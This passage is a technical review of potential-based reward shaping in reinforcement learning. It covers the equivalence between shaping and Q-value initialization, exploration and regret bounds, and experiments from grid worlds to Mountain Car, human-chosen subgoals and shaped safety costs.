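A shaped learner starts from some table of Q-values and receives r + F. An unshaped learner receives only r, but each of its Q-values starts Φ(s) higher than the shaped learner's. The claim is that if both go through the same states, actions and environment rewards with the same learning rate, the gap between their tables stays at Φ(s) after every update.

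The proof is by induction. The gap is Φ(s) at the start, so assume it is still Φ(s) just before a step from s to s′, and write Q for the shaped learner's table. The unshaped learner's error on that step is

r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action, it can come out of the maximum, which gives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The second and third terms add up to F, so this is also the shaped learner's error. Both learners therefore change their entry by the same amount, and the gap remains Φ(s).

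In the five-cell corridor, with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, the shaped learner's first step right from cell 2 raised its Q-value from 0 to 0.6. If an unshaped learner starts with Q-values of −3 in cell 2 and −2 in cell 3, the same step gives an error of 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 and raises its Q-value from −3 to −2.4. The unshaped learner's Q-value is 3 below the shaped learner's both before and after the update. Both learners give the goal a value of zero on the last step of an episode, so the equivalence holds only if the goal's potential is zero, which policy invariance also requires.

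Equal updates lead to equal behaviour only if the learner's rule for choosing actions depends solely on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. Examples are ε-greedy choice and soft-max, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value. Choosing actions in proportion to their Q-values is not advantage-based. With Q-values of 1 and 3, the learner would pick the better action 75% of the time, but after adding 100 to both, it would pick that action only about half the time.

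With an advantage-based rule, the two learners have the same chance of taking each action at every step, so their training runs have the same probability distribution. The result also holds for Sarsa and for versions with eligibility traces, which pass each error back to recently visited states. When Q-values are stored in a table, Wiewiora advises putting Φ into the starting Q-values and leaving out F.

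The equivalence also explains why a fixed potential loses influence during learning. At α = 0.5, each update halves the weight of an entry's own starting value, so about 3% of it remains after five updates. Other starting values affect the entry indirectly, through the estimates for neighbouring states, but that influence also fades as the learner visits those states.

### How starting values change the search

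Wiewiora cites a 1996 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of how long a learner takes to reach a goal for the first time. In deterministic tasks, where an action always has the same result, a learner with optimistic starting values reaches the goal in time at most polynomial in the number of states and actions. If the starting values are below the correct ones, the search can take exponential time.

The time needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with its distance, as in a corridor with trapdoors. A step right moves the learner one cell on, as before, but a step left drops it back to the first cell. If every Q-value starts at 0 and the only reward is at the goal, the learner chooses at random until it steps right n times in a row, where n is the distance to the goal. This takes 2^(n+1) − 2 steps on average, which is 14 for a goal three steps away and about 2.1 million for a goal 20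 steps away. The ordinary corridor is much easier, because a wrong step there loses only one cell of progress.

If every cell short of the goal has a potential of 1, the potential is optimistic, because no cell's best return is higher than 1. Each step that stops short of the goal earns F = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so an action looks worse once the learner has tried it. The learner then turns to actions it has tried less often and searches systematically instead of randomly. A potential can therefore speed up learning even if it doesn't show which states are closer to the goal.

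The same reasoning explains why the negative distance failed as a potential in the long corridor. Twenty cells from the goal, using that potential is equivalent to starting every Q-value at −20, although the correct values are slightly above zero. A first step in either direction therefore looks like an improvement. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes adding a constant to the potential to correct such mismatches. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount.

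A bonus for rarely visited states also makes a learner optimistic. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) compares such a bonus with a learned shaping reward on a chain of states, for a simplified learner rather than standard Q-learning. The program works out the shaping reward from the learner's own successes. With arms of 20 states on either side of the start, its formulas give the following amounts of experience:

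| What the learner receives | Experience needed |
|---|---|
| Environment reward only | at least 1,048,575 |
| Learned shaping reward | at least 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus | 840 |
| Both | at most 42 |

The learned shaping reward by itself cuts learning time by only about half, because it gives no guidance until the learner has reached the goal by chance. After that first success, it shows the best action in every state. The bonus shortens the search for the first success, but the learner must still spread the goal's value backwards slowly. A hand-written potential is available from the first step, so it can speed up both the search and the spread of value.

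### Where the equivalence stops

A program can set each entry of a table separately, but a neural network's outputs for different states share the same weights. To start the network at Φ, the designer would first have to train it to reproduce Φ, and early updates in a few states could then spoil the values in other states. If F stays in the reward, the network never needs to represent Φ. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that shaping and initialization are equivalent for nonlinear function approximation or for action rules that depend on absolute Q-values.

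The algebra still holds if the program computes each Q-value as a fixed Φ(s) plus the network's output. The errors and weight changes are then the same as those of a shaped learner. However, this keeps Φ outside the network instead of loading it into the starting weights. Wiewiora expected shaping to remain useful in continuous state spaces, where there is no finite table to fill in.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the invariance guarantee to potentials that change during training. No single choice of starting values can reproduce the effect of such a potential, even in a table. Suppose Φ is zero everywhere for the first 100 updates and then becomes minus the distance to the goal. An unshaped learner would need the same starting value in cell 2 as the shaped learner to match it before the change, but a value lower by 3 to match it afterwards.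 A changing potential can also add advice during training that the designer did not have when choosing the starting values.

### The ideal potential

Ng, Harada and Russell had already suggested the ideal potential described earlier, the best return available from each state. It is known as the optimal value function, V*, and in the corridor it gives these rewards:

| Cell | Φ = V* | r + F for a step right | r + F for a step left |
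|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | (no such step) |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

For a step right from cell 1, 2 or 3, F is zero. On the step into the goal, F is −1 and cancels the goal's reward of 1.

Ng and colleagues explained the advantage by saying that the learner would only have to learn the non-zero Q-values. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, found this unsatisfying, because a learner has no way of knowing in advance which Q-values are zero. Their own explanation concerns the immediate reward. With Φ = V*, the expected value of r + F for an action is

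Q*(s,a) − max Q*(s,a′)

where the maximum is over all actions in s. The best action gives zero and every other action gives a negative number, equal to what the learner loses by taking it. A mistake therefore shows up at once, and the learner never has to wonder whether an apparent loss will pay off later. In a task with chance in it, this holds only on average. A good action can still be followed by a negative reward if the learner is unlucky in where it lands.

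Zou and colleagues describe the potential Φ = V* as optimal for assigning credit and for learning efficiency, but it does not always need the least experience. In the corridor, a step right under this potential leaves its Q-value at 0, equal to that of the untried step left. The learner must therefore eventually step left once in each of cells 2, 3 and 4 to rule it out. Each of those steps wastes two moves, for a total of six over training. With minus the distance as the potential, a first step right in a cell earns so much that the learner never tries left there, so it wastes only three moves on average.

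The distance-based potential does better here because its values start too low and the learner's early preferences between actions happen to be right. Twenty cells from the goal, those preferences can be wrong, as we saw. V* is reliable at any distance because a step left always earns less than zero. But the signal weakens with distance, and a step left earns about −0.026 at 20 cells from the goal and about −0.000006 at 100 cells. A table can store a difference that small, but a neural network's errors could easily hide it.

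The practical question is how good an approximation of V* has to be. The two main ways to answer it are to analyze how soon the rewards point to the right action and how far the estimate may be from V*.

### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difficulty of a task by its reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. A task has a reward horizon of h if, in every state the best policy can visit (the critical region), the best plan for the next h steps begins with the action that is best for the whole task. The definition also requires that the random variation in the returns not be too large compared with the difference between the best plan and its rivals.

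Without shaping, the corridor has a reward horizon of 3 when the learner starts in cell 2, because every shorter plan from that cell collects zero reward. Shaping with minus the distance to the goal as the potential reduces the horizon to 1, because looking one step ahead is then enough to see that right is better than left.

Laud and DeJong built an algorithm, HORIZON_LEARN, around this idea. When it reaches a state where it has not yet settled on an action, it tries every h-step plan from that state the same number of times. It then settles on the first action of the plan with the best average return and marks the state as known. In a known state it takes the chosen action and so reaches later states that are not yet known. It stops after enough consecutive episodes have passed through only known states.

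This algorithm's learning time depends on the size of the critical region, not the total number of states, and grows more slowly than the square of that size. Standard guarantees for reinforcement learning, by contrast, require the learner to visit every state many times. The difference matters in the hall a thousand cells wide, where nearly all the cells are irrelevant to the best route.

The computation this algorithm needs grows exponentially with the reward horizon, because the number of plans does. With two actions and no randomness, there are 2 plans of one step, 32 of five steps and about a million of 20 steps. Randomness makes the number grow faster, since a plan must specify an action for each possible next state. If shaping cut the horizon from 20 to 1, the algorithm would need much less computation.

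An ordinary Q-learner may not get the same saving in the long corridor. Twenty cells from the goal, the distance-based shaping reward is still larger for a step right than for a step left, so the reward horizon is 1 and HORIZON_LEARN would identify the correct action after trying both directions. A greedy Q-learner that tries left first goes left again without trying right. A short reward horizon guarantees that the feedback is enough to identify the correct action, but the learner still has to collect enough of that feedback to compare the actions.

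In his thesis, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) relaxed the definition so that a nearly best action is good enough. He also found the shaping reward that always brings the horizon down to 1. He calls it opportunity value, and it is the benefit of being in the state an action leads to rather than the state it started from. This is the discounted change in V*, so his ideal shaping reward is the same as potential-based shaping with Φ = V*.

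### A test on a simulated walker

Because their proof covered only their own algorithm, Laud and DeJong also ran an experiment using standard Q-learning with ε-greedy action selection. A simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in a fixed time, which allowed about 30 actions per episode. They used the best shaping function from their earlier work on the same robot and varied how often the learner received the shaping reward. In one condition, the reward came after every action. In others, the program accumulated it over five or fifteen actions and then gave the learner the average.

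They ran each condition ten times and noted the first episode at which the average distance reached 11 metres:

| Shaping reward paid | Episodes to reach 11 m |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Learning was clearly faster when feedback came earlier. The measure was distance walked rather than shaped reward, so the learner was not just getting better at collecting the shaping reward F. Shaping helped even when it came only twice per episode.

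Increasing the feedback delay from one action to fifteen roughly tripled the number of episodes, a far smaller slowdown than HORIZON_LEARN's exponential growth in learning time would suggest. This is unsurprising, because a Q-learner uses what it learns about a state for every plan that passes through it, instead of testing each plan separately.

I would be cautious about reading the table as a pure effect of delay.

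Because the program gave the average of the saved-up rewards instead of their sum, the learner that waited fifteen actions also received only about a fifteenth as much shaping reward in total. Some of its slower progress may therefore come from weaker shaping rather than the delay. Laud and DeJong also inferred the shaping function's accuracy from how well it worked, and did not measure the reward horizon directly.

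### Bounds for an approximate value function

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes shaping in terms of exploration. In the worst case, even the best general-purpose exploration methods must visit every state at least once, which is too much in a large task. Designers usually rely on shaping instead, and the paper examines whether theory can justify this practice.

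They measured learning speed by regret, the total return an agent loses over all its episodes by not following the best policy from the start. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, modifies an existing method that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and plans with them. That method adds a bonus to each action's reward, and the bonus shrinks as the agent takes that action more often. The agent therefore overestimates unfamiliar actions and tries them.

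The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value function, and the algorithm uses it in two places. It scales the bonuses by Ṽ, so the agent spends less effort on states that seem to be worth little. It also caps its own value for each state at βṼ(s), where β is a number of at least 1 that allows for error in the estimate. The main assumption is that this cap is never too low:

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

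The cap lets the agent stop exploring whole regions of the state space. If an action looks worse than the best one even when we value the next state at its cap, the agent will soon stop taking that action, and it will stop visiting any state it can reach only through such actions.

Suppose an agent has 20 steps left and is five steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step spent there. The best return is 15. After one step in the wrong direction it falls to 13, and we assume Ṽ gives this value correctly. With β = 1.1, the cap is 1.1 × 13 = 14.3, which is below 15, so the agent can rule out the wrong direction immediately. With β = 1.2, the cap is 15.6, so the agent has to look further. After two wrong steps the best return is 11, and the cap for a third is 10.8, so the agent can rule out going any further in that direction.

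The regret bound includes only the states that remain after this pruning. Its leading term grows with the square root of their number, so removing half the states lowers the term by about 30%, and removing 99% lowers it by a factor of ten. The bound also replaces one factor of the episode length H with the highest cap, which lowers the bound if the achievable returns are well below H. A further term accounts for the visits the agent needs before it can rule out the bad actions, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

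Gupta and colleagues ran their experiments in small mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They made Ṽ by multiplying the true V* in each state by a random factor within the range set by β. The version with both changes generally had the lowest regret, followed by the cap alone, scaled bonuses alone and the original method.

How much shaping helped depended on the maze. The gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a corridor, with the goal to the left and many useless states to the right. It was much smaller when the agent and the goal were at opposite ends, because any exploration led towards the goal and there was little to prune. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference to performance, but very large values made it worse, especially in corridors with only a few routes to the goal. An algorithm that chose β during training did about as well as one given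 β in advance, as long as the errors in Ṽ were moderate.

These results show how useful the information in a good potential can be, but they do not describe the shaped Q-learning update, because UCBVI-Shaped is given the reward function, builds a model of the transitions and never adds F to the reward.

### A bound for Q-learning with exploration bonuses

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) comes closer to plain Q-learning. It analyses a version that adds an ordinary potential-based shaping term F to each update and needs no model of the transitions. Unlike the plain method, this version also adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, always takes the action with the highest resulting value, and limits how high its state values can go.

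Their condition on the potential is

V*(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ H

where H is the number of steps in an episode and no step pays more than 1. The potential must never underestimate a state, but it should not exceed the largest possible return either. The lower limit fits Wiewiora's equivalence: a potential of at least V* corresponds to optimistic starting values, which are the ones that make the search efficient.

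Without shaping, the known regret bound for this kind of learner adds up a cost for each pair of state and action. The cost is proportional to H⁶ divided by the gap, which is the return the learner loses by taking that action instead of the best one. Li and colleagues proved that with shaping the factor falls to H⁵ for pairs that meet

r − Φ(s) + 2E[Φ(s′)] + gap ≤ V*(s)

For these pairs, the potential is accurate enough to show that the action is not worth exploring further. If episodes last 30 steps, these pairs' part of the bound is 30 times smaller, while the part for all other pairs stays the same.

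If Φ equals V* and rewards are never negative, every suboptimal action meets the condition. If Φ is H in every state, the potential satisfies Li and colleagues' requirement, but no suboptimal action before the last step meets the condition, so the bound does not improve. A safe overestimate therefore does not guarantee faster learning, and the benefit depends on how close the overestimate is to V*.

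This is reportedly the first regret bound of its kind for potential-based shaping in a learner that explores without a model. The bound is an upper limit on regret, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that the learner will be faster by the same factor in a given task. It also relies on the exploration bonus and does not extend to ε-greedy Q-learning.

Li and colleagues calculated their potentials from records of other agents' behaviour. Such records can mislead if those agents could see something that the learner can't. In their example of a walking robot, being stable is worth 5.5 and being unstable is worth 5.0. Values calculated in the standard way from an incompetent walker's records were −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, which would steer the robot away from stability. To avoid this, Li and colleagues assumed the best possible outcome whenever the recorded agent had chosen a different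 action. This gave 9.5 for stable and 9.0 for unstable. Both values are too high, as the condition requires, but they correctly rank stable above unstable.

The tests of the method used four grid worlds where wind could push the agent off course. The agents in the records could see the wind, but the learner could not. In an empty grid, the method's potential performed the same as cruder ones from the same records. In three grids with lava, the cruder potentials slowed learning by drawing the learner towards routes that were safe only for an agent that could see the wind. With the cautious overestimates, the learner found the best policy efficiently.

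The comparison with the unshaped learner is harder to interpret because its poor results reflect an unsuitable starting point as well as the lack of a shaping reward. Li and colleagues expected this learner to do badly in these grids mainly because it is designed for rewards between 0 and 1, while the grids have penalties, and because it starts all its values at H.

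## Controlled experiments with shaping rewards written by people

In a controlled test of shaping, the experimenter trains the same learner on the same task with and without F, and compares how much experience each version needs. The experiments below use potentials that a person wrote or subgoals that a person chose.

### The 1999 grid worlds

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which presented the invariance theorem, also reported the earliest of these tests. The agent starts in one corner of an n by n grid and has to reach the opposite corner. At each step it tries to move in one of four directions; the move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the best policy is the quickest one.

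Ng, Harada and Russell based the potential on a rough estimate of the time remaining. Away from the walls, a random move is as likely to bring the agent nearer to the goal as to take it farther away, so a move aimed at the goal gains 0.8 cells on average. An agent d cells away therefore needs about d/0.8 steps, where d is the Manhattan distance (rows plus columns). The potential is minus this estimate:

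Φ₀(s) = −d/0.8

In a 10 by 10 grid, for example, the start is 18 cells from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. They also tried half of this potential, 0.5Φ₀, which ranks the cells in the same order but halves the estimated times. The learner then receives the following totals of r + F:

| Result of the move | No shaping | 0.5Φ₀ | Φ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell nearer | −1 | −0.375 | +0.25 |
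| No movement | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One cell farther | −1 | −1.625 | −2.25 |

Suppose all Q-values start at 0. With the full potential, a step that brings the agent closer to the goal raises that action's Q-value above those of the untried actions, so the agent repeats it. With half the potential, even a useful step lowers the action's Q-value. The agent then tries the other actions before it settles on one, but it can still rank them. Without shaping, all moves look equally bad until information from the goal has spread back.

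Learning was faster with shaping, and the gap should widen as the grid grows, because doubling the side length n doubles the length of the route but quadruples the number of cells. An unshaped learner that starts with all values at 0 overestimates them everywhere, so it has to lower the values over much of the grid before it can identify the direct route as the best. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shaped learner is equivalent to one that starts with nearly correct values, so it can ignore most of the grid.

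This supports the claim that shaping scales, but it is an easy case because an agent that always moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest potential Φ₀ would take a shortest route without learning anything.

A second task gives the learner less help. The agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, and the state records which flags it holds. Ng and colleagues built the potential from these subgoals. If t is the estimated length of the journey in steps and k is the number of flags collected, then

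Φ₀(s) = −(5 − k − 0.5)t/5

The journey has five legs, and the 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway through the current one. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. It doesn't change between flags, so without discounting F is zero there. The learner therefore has to find each flag without help from the shaping reward, which comes only when it reaches the flag. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁, and with no shaping.

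### The threshold for a useful first step

Whether a useful step looks good to the agent depends on the shaping reward F, the environment reward and the starting Q-values. Müller and Kudenko work out how in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose every Q-value starts at the same number, Q₀. When the learner first tries an action, the best value in the next state is still Q₀, so the update moves the action's value from Q₀ towards r + F + γQ₀. The value rises only if

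r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

A greedy learner repeats an action above this threshold because it looks better than the untried ones, and avoids an action below it because it looks worse. With a good shaping reward, a step should therefore be above the threshold if it increases the potential, below it if it decreases the potential, and at or below it if the potential stays the same.

In the 1999 grid, γ is 1, so the threshold is zero whatever the starting values. A useful step yields a total reward of +0.25 with Φ₀, which is above the threshold, and −0.375 with 0.5Φ₀, which is below it.

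The threshold also exposes a fault in the five-cell corridor. Suppose the learner in cell 1 can step left into the wall and stay where it is. The potential there is −4, so bumping the wall earns

F = 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4

With starting values of 0, the threshold is 0, and bumping the wall looks like progress. If the learner bumps the wall first, it keeps doing so until an exploratory move takes it right. After four bumps at α = 0.5, the Q-value of bumping is 0.74. A first step right raises that action's value only to 0.65, so the learner will prefer bumping the wall again if it returns to cell 1.

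This incentive is false but temporary, so it doesn't contradict the invariance theorem. Once the table has converged, stepping right from cell 1 has a value of 4.73, compared with 4.66 for bumping the wall. The false incentive does little harm in a short corridor, because the learner starts in cell 2 and rarely returns to cell 1, but a larger task can have many such places.

### Shifting and scaling the potential

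If the starting values or the step rewards cause the mismatch, Müller and Kudenko suggest a simple correction. They add the same constant to the potential of every state except the terminal ones:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

This adds b to the shaping reward for every step that doesn't end the episode, since γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b. Write r for the reward of an ordinary step, and choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

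The environment reward and the starting value then drop out of the condition, which becomes F > 0 for a useful step. The designer can apply the correction without changing the starting values, which is convenient with a neural network because its initial outputs are hard to set.

The correction can mislead the agent at the end of an episode, because terminal states must keep a potential of zero to preserve the best policy, so the constant doesn't cancel on the last step. A large negative shift makes every ending look attractive, and a large positive one makes every ending look bad, including the goal.

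The corridor shows the second problem. Its starting values and ordinary rewards are already zero, so the formula gives b = 0 and leaves the false incentive at the wall in place. A larger shift, adding 4 to the potential of every cell short of the goal, would remove that incentive because bumping the wall would then earn exactly 0. But it would also raise the potential of cell 4 to 3, so the step into the goal would bring 1 − 3 = −2, penalizing the learner the first time it succeeds.

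Multiplying the potential by a constant can't remove the reward for bumping into the wall either. A factor of one half only reduces it from 0.4 to 0.2.

There is also a limit on the size of the potential. Entering the goal should look good, while any other ending, such as running out of time, should look bad. For a state from which the agent could reach either kind of ending, this requires

r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀

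where r_goal is the reward for entering the goal. With the corridor's rewards and starting values of 0, all such potentials have to lie between 0 and 1. If every step costs 1, including the one that reaches the goal, the two limits coincide and no potential satisfies them. In such a task, potential-based shaping cannot make the goal look good at first and every other ending look bad.

### False incentives from small steps

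Even a potential that respects these limits can go wrong if it changes too little from one state to the next. Suppose a positive potential rises by δ on a step. The shaping reward is γ(Φ + δ) − Φ, which is negative whenever

δ < Φ(1 − γ)/γ

Suppose a corridor starts 20 steps from the goal, and the potential rises evenly from 0 at the start to 0.95 in the last cell before the goal. With γ = 0.9, the first nine steps towards the goal earn a positive F, which encourages the learner to move forward. The tenth step earns zero, and the next nine earn a negative F, which discourages the learner from moving forward.

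With a negative potential the error is a positive reward for a small step backwards, usually far from the goal, as in the long corridor. (Müller and Kudenko's prose places both errors at the opposite ends of the journey, but this doesn't follow from the formula for F.)

With a continuous potential, some steps will always be small enough that F gets the wrong sign. To address this, Müller and Kudenko make the potential grow exponentially. If each useful step multiplies the potential by the same factor, F is positive as long as that factor exceeds 1/γ, however high the potential already is. With γ = 0.95, a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1 gives correct signs up to a distance of about 20 steps. Raising 32 to the power of that potential extends the range to 67 steps. They used this base of 32 in the experiments with distance, pole angle and speed described below.

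### Tests of the starting values

Their first experiment uses the ideal potential, Φ = V*, in a grid of 25 by 25 cells with a reward of 1 at the far corner. With this potential, the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less, yet the learner did not converge within 100,000 training steps when its Q-values started at −1 or at 1. When they started at 0, it converged fast but took many more steps to become stable, because untried actions had the same Q-value as the best ones.

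The threshold explains both failures. With γ = 0.95, the value in their other grids, a starting value of 1 gives a threshold of 0.05, which no step can reach. Every action the learner tries looks worse than every action it hasn't tried, so it has to try them all repeatedly. A starting value of −1 gives a threshold of −0.05. More than 14 cells from the goal, a step in the wrong direction loses less than 0.05, so it stays above the threshold and the learner tends to repeat it.

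The paper gives 0.01 as the best starting value, but the figure was probably meant to be −0.01. The paper describes the value as pessimistic about the best actions, whereas 0.01 puts the threshold slightly above zero, so a best action that earns 0 falls short of it. The argument requires a value just below zero, and in this grid anything between about −0.09 and 0 satisfies the condition everywhere. The good result alone doesn't prove that the sign is a misprint, since a start of +0.01 could also have worked reasonably well because the learner would quickly try each action and see the difference.

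In the next set of grids, Müller and Kudenko replaced V* with a potential based on the Manhattan distance to the goal. They combined starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with several shifts b, and trained five times for each combination. An episode ended after 250 steps if the agent hadn't reached the goal.

In the version with a reward only at the goal, the learner reached the best policy within 250,000 training steps only when b matched the starting value. The matching shifts were −0.05, 0 and 0.05, so an error of 0.05 per step was enough to keep the learner from reaching the best policy in that time, even with a potential that its designers describe as a perfect oracle for the task.

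In the version where every step gives a reward of -1, only the matching shift brought the learner to the best policy within the budget, but not reliably. Some runs converged very quickly and others never did, because of the time limit. With starting values of 0, the correct b is 1, which lowers every potential by 20 except that of the state where the episode stops, which stays at zero. The shift alone therefore adds 20 to the shaping reward for the last step, even if the agent has only run out of time. In later episodes, some learners kept moving back and forth into the place where this had happened.

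In theory such a learner eventually escapes, once random moves have taken it to the real goal often enough. Müller and Kudenko suggest that longer episodes would help. Another option is to treat the time limit as an interruption instead of an ending, which would remove the bonus for running out of time.

### Cart Pole and Mountain Car

Müller and Kudenko also tested the shift with a deep Q-network, or DQN, which computes Q-values with a neural network and trains on stored transitions. They did ten training runs for each setting, with γ = 0.99. An untrained network's Q-values mostly lay between −1 and 1. Values in that range would change the correct b by at most 0.01, so Müller and Kudenko corrected only for the environment reward.

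In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole tips too far, the cart leaves its track or 500 steps have passed. The potential is highest when the pole is vertical and doesn't depend on the cart's position. When b was zero or negative, the shaped learner improved faster than the unshaped one and ended with a better policy. When b was positive, the shaped learner scored close to zero.

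This failure is expected because of the terminal states. Setting b to 1 lowers all potentials by 100, so the shaping reward for dropping the pole rises by 100. Keeping the pole up is still the best policy in the long run, but the learner first finds a large immediate reward for failing.

The formula gives a value of about −1 for b here, but zero and other negative values also worked, so the experiment supports the direction of the correction more than its exact size. Cart Pole is also easy enough for the network to learn without help.

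Mountain Car is harder. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Each step gives a reward of −1 and an episode stops after 200 steps, so all episodes in which the car fails to reach the top have the same return. The potential is the car's speed, which is a useful but imperfect guide because the car has to slow down each time it turns round.

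Here only b = 0 and b = 1 produced a policy that reliably solved the task. The unshaped learner did not. Results were best with b = 1, the value the formula gives. The ten runs varied little, and the trap at the time limit did not appear. This is better evidence for shaping than the grids, because the potential left much of the solution for the learner to find.

### Subgoals from people who are not experts

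Many people who couldn't write a potential function could name a useful subgoal, a state to reach on the way to the goal. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, collected subgoals from people and turned them into potentials. Ten participants, half of them computer science students, marked two subgoals in each of two navigation tasks. For a third task, in which a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, five other participants typed instructions as if they were teaching a child. All five gave the same two subgoals: move the gripper to where it can grasp the object, then grasp it.

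The potential is the number of subgoals the agent has reached in the right order, multiplied by a constant η. It is similar to the flags potential from 1999, except that the participants choose the flags.

They compared this method with three others. One used randomly placed subgoals, and one had no shaping. The third, a naive version, gave a potential of η to the subgoal state itself and zero everywhere else. The learner was Sarsa with a table in the four-room maze. In a game where the agent steers a ball past obstacles, it was an actor-critic method, which learns a policy directly alongside its value estimates. The robot arm used DDPG, a neural-network method for continuous actions. The average training time needed to reach a given standard was as follows:

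| Task and standard | Participants' subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Naive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, under 50 steps (episodes) | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Ball game, under 1,000 steps (episodes) | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm, 60% success (epochs) | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

The naive version is potential-based and leaves the best policy unchanged, but in the four rooms, learning took seven times as long as it did without shaping. The potential falls back to zero when the agent leaves a subgoal, so leaving brings a penalty of η. Bumping into a wall at the subgoal brings only a hundredth of that penalty, which encourages the agent to stay. A potential that counts the subgoals reached does not drop when the agent leaves one.

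In the four-rooms maze, random subgoals worked almost as well as those the participants chose. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65% of randomly chosen states in that maze lie on a best route, compared with about 20% in the ball game and none in the robot arm task. In the arm task, random subgoals were worse than no shaping. Human knowledge therefore seems to have mattered most where useful subgoals were hard to find by chance.

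Some of the differences in the averages were not statistically significant. In the ball game, participants' subgoals were significantly better than no shaping by three of the four standards, but not by the strictest (under 500 steps). With the arm, they were significantly better than random subgoals and the naive version at 60% success, but not significantly better than the unshaped learner in any test. The final success rate was 73% with participants' subgoals and 63% without shaping.

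In the four rooms, the difference between participants' subgoals and no shaping was not statistically significant. I would not read much into this, because the same analysis included the naive version, whose results varied so widely that they could hide a real difference between the others. Taking the published standard deviations and numbers of runs at face value, the gap of 18 episodes is about ten times its standard error. The runs aren't fully independent, though, because only ten people supplied the subgoals.

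The method's performance depended heavily on η. In the four rooms, 0.01 worked best of the five values tested, and a value of 1 made learning worse. The limit on the size of the potential may explain this. With η = 1, an agent that has reached both subgoals has a potential of 2, so it receives 1 − 2 = −1 for entering the goal, compared with 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 when η = 0.01.

Okudo and Yamada extend the invariance proof to potentials that depend on the agent's history. The standard proof already covers this case if the state includes the number of subgoals reached, as it did with the flags. But their table for the four rooms has entries only for the agent's location and action, so visits with different potentials update the same entry. The simple argument that shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state equally therefore doesn't quite apply.

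### Shaping a safety cost

The experiments so far add F to a reward. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) instead added it to a safety cost, and one of their two potentials made learning worse.

The agent moves around a slippery 15 by 15 grid and collects a reward of 1 whenever it enters certain coloured cells. If it enters a bomb cell, it must stay there for one more step. An automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, tracks whether the agent is close to breaking this rule. Each violation has a cost of 1.

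RECREG trains two policies, one to collect reward and one to stay safe. When the first policy's action looks too risky, the program uses an action from the second instead. Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with QL-λ, a simpler method that subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and runs Q-learning on the result.

They then added potential-based terms to the cost. They computed one potential by solving the automaton as a small planning problem. This potential was higher for states closer to a violation, so the learner was penalized for approaching a violation as well as for committing one. The other potential was the number of transitions needed to return to the automaton's starting state, which encouraged the agent to finish any risky sequence quickly.

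| Potential added to the cost | RECREG | QL-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to a violation | Slightly unstable, settled on a worse policy | Collapsed to a safe policy that earned no reward |
| Distance back to the start | More stable, reached the best policy | Safer and higher reward |

Both potentials seem sensible and use the same automaton, so it would have been hard to predict which would fail. Goodall and Belardinelli see the collapse as a sign that penalty methods are hard to tune, since a small change in the cost can upset the balance between reward and safety. QL-λ also multiplies the shaping term by λ, which is 10 for this grid, so a poorly chosen shaping term becomes ten times as strong.

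In theory, the multiplied term is still potential-based and should leave the best trade-off unchanged. The learning curves don't show whether the learner failed to find that trade-off or the program broke one of the theorem's conditions, for example at the end of an episode. The test shows that a potential-based shaping reward can ruin learning in practice, though it covers only one safety rule in one grid.

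### What small tasks can show about scaling

In the open grids, an agent could reach the goal just by following the potential, so these experiments show how much a learner can gain from better advice than a designer has for a hard problem.

Mountain Car and the robot arm are more informative in this respect because their potentials leave the agent with something difficult to learn. Laud and DeJong's simulated walker is also more informative. But each experiment uses a task of only one size, so it can show that shaping saved experience in that task but not whether the saving persists or grows as the task gets harder.

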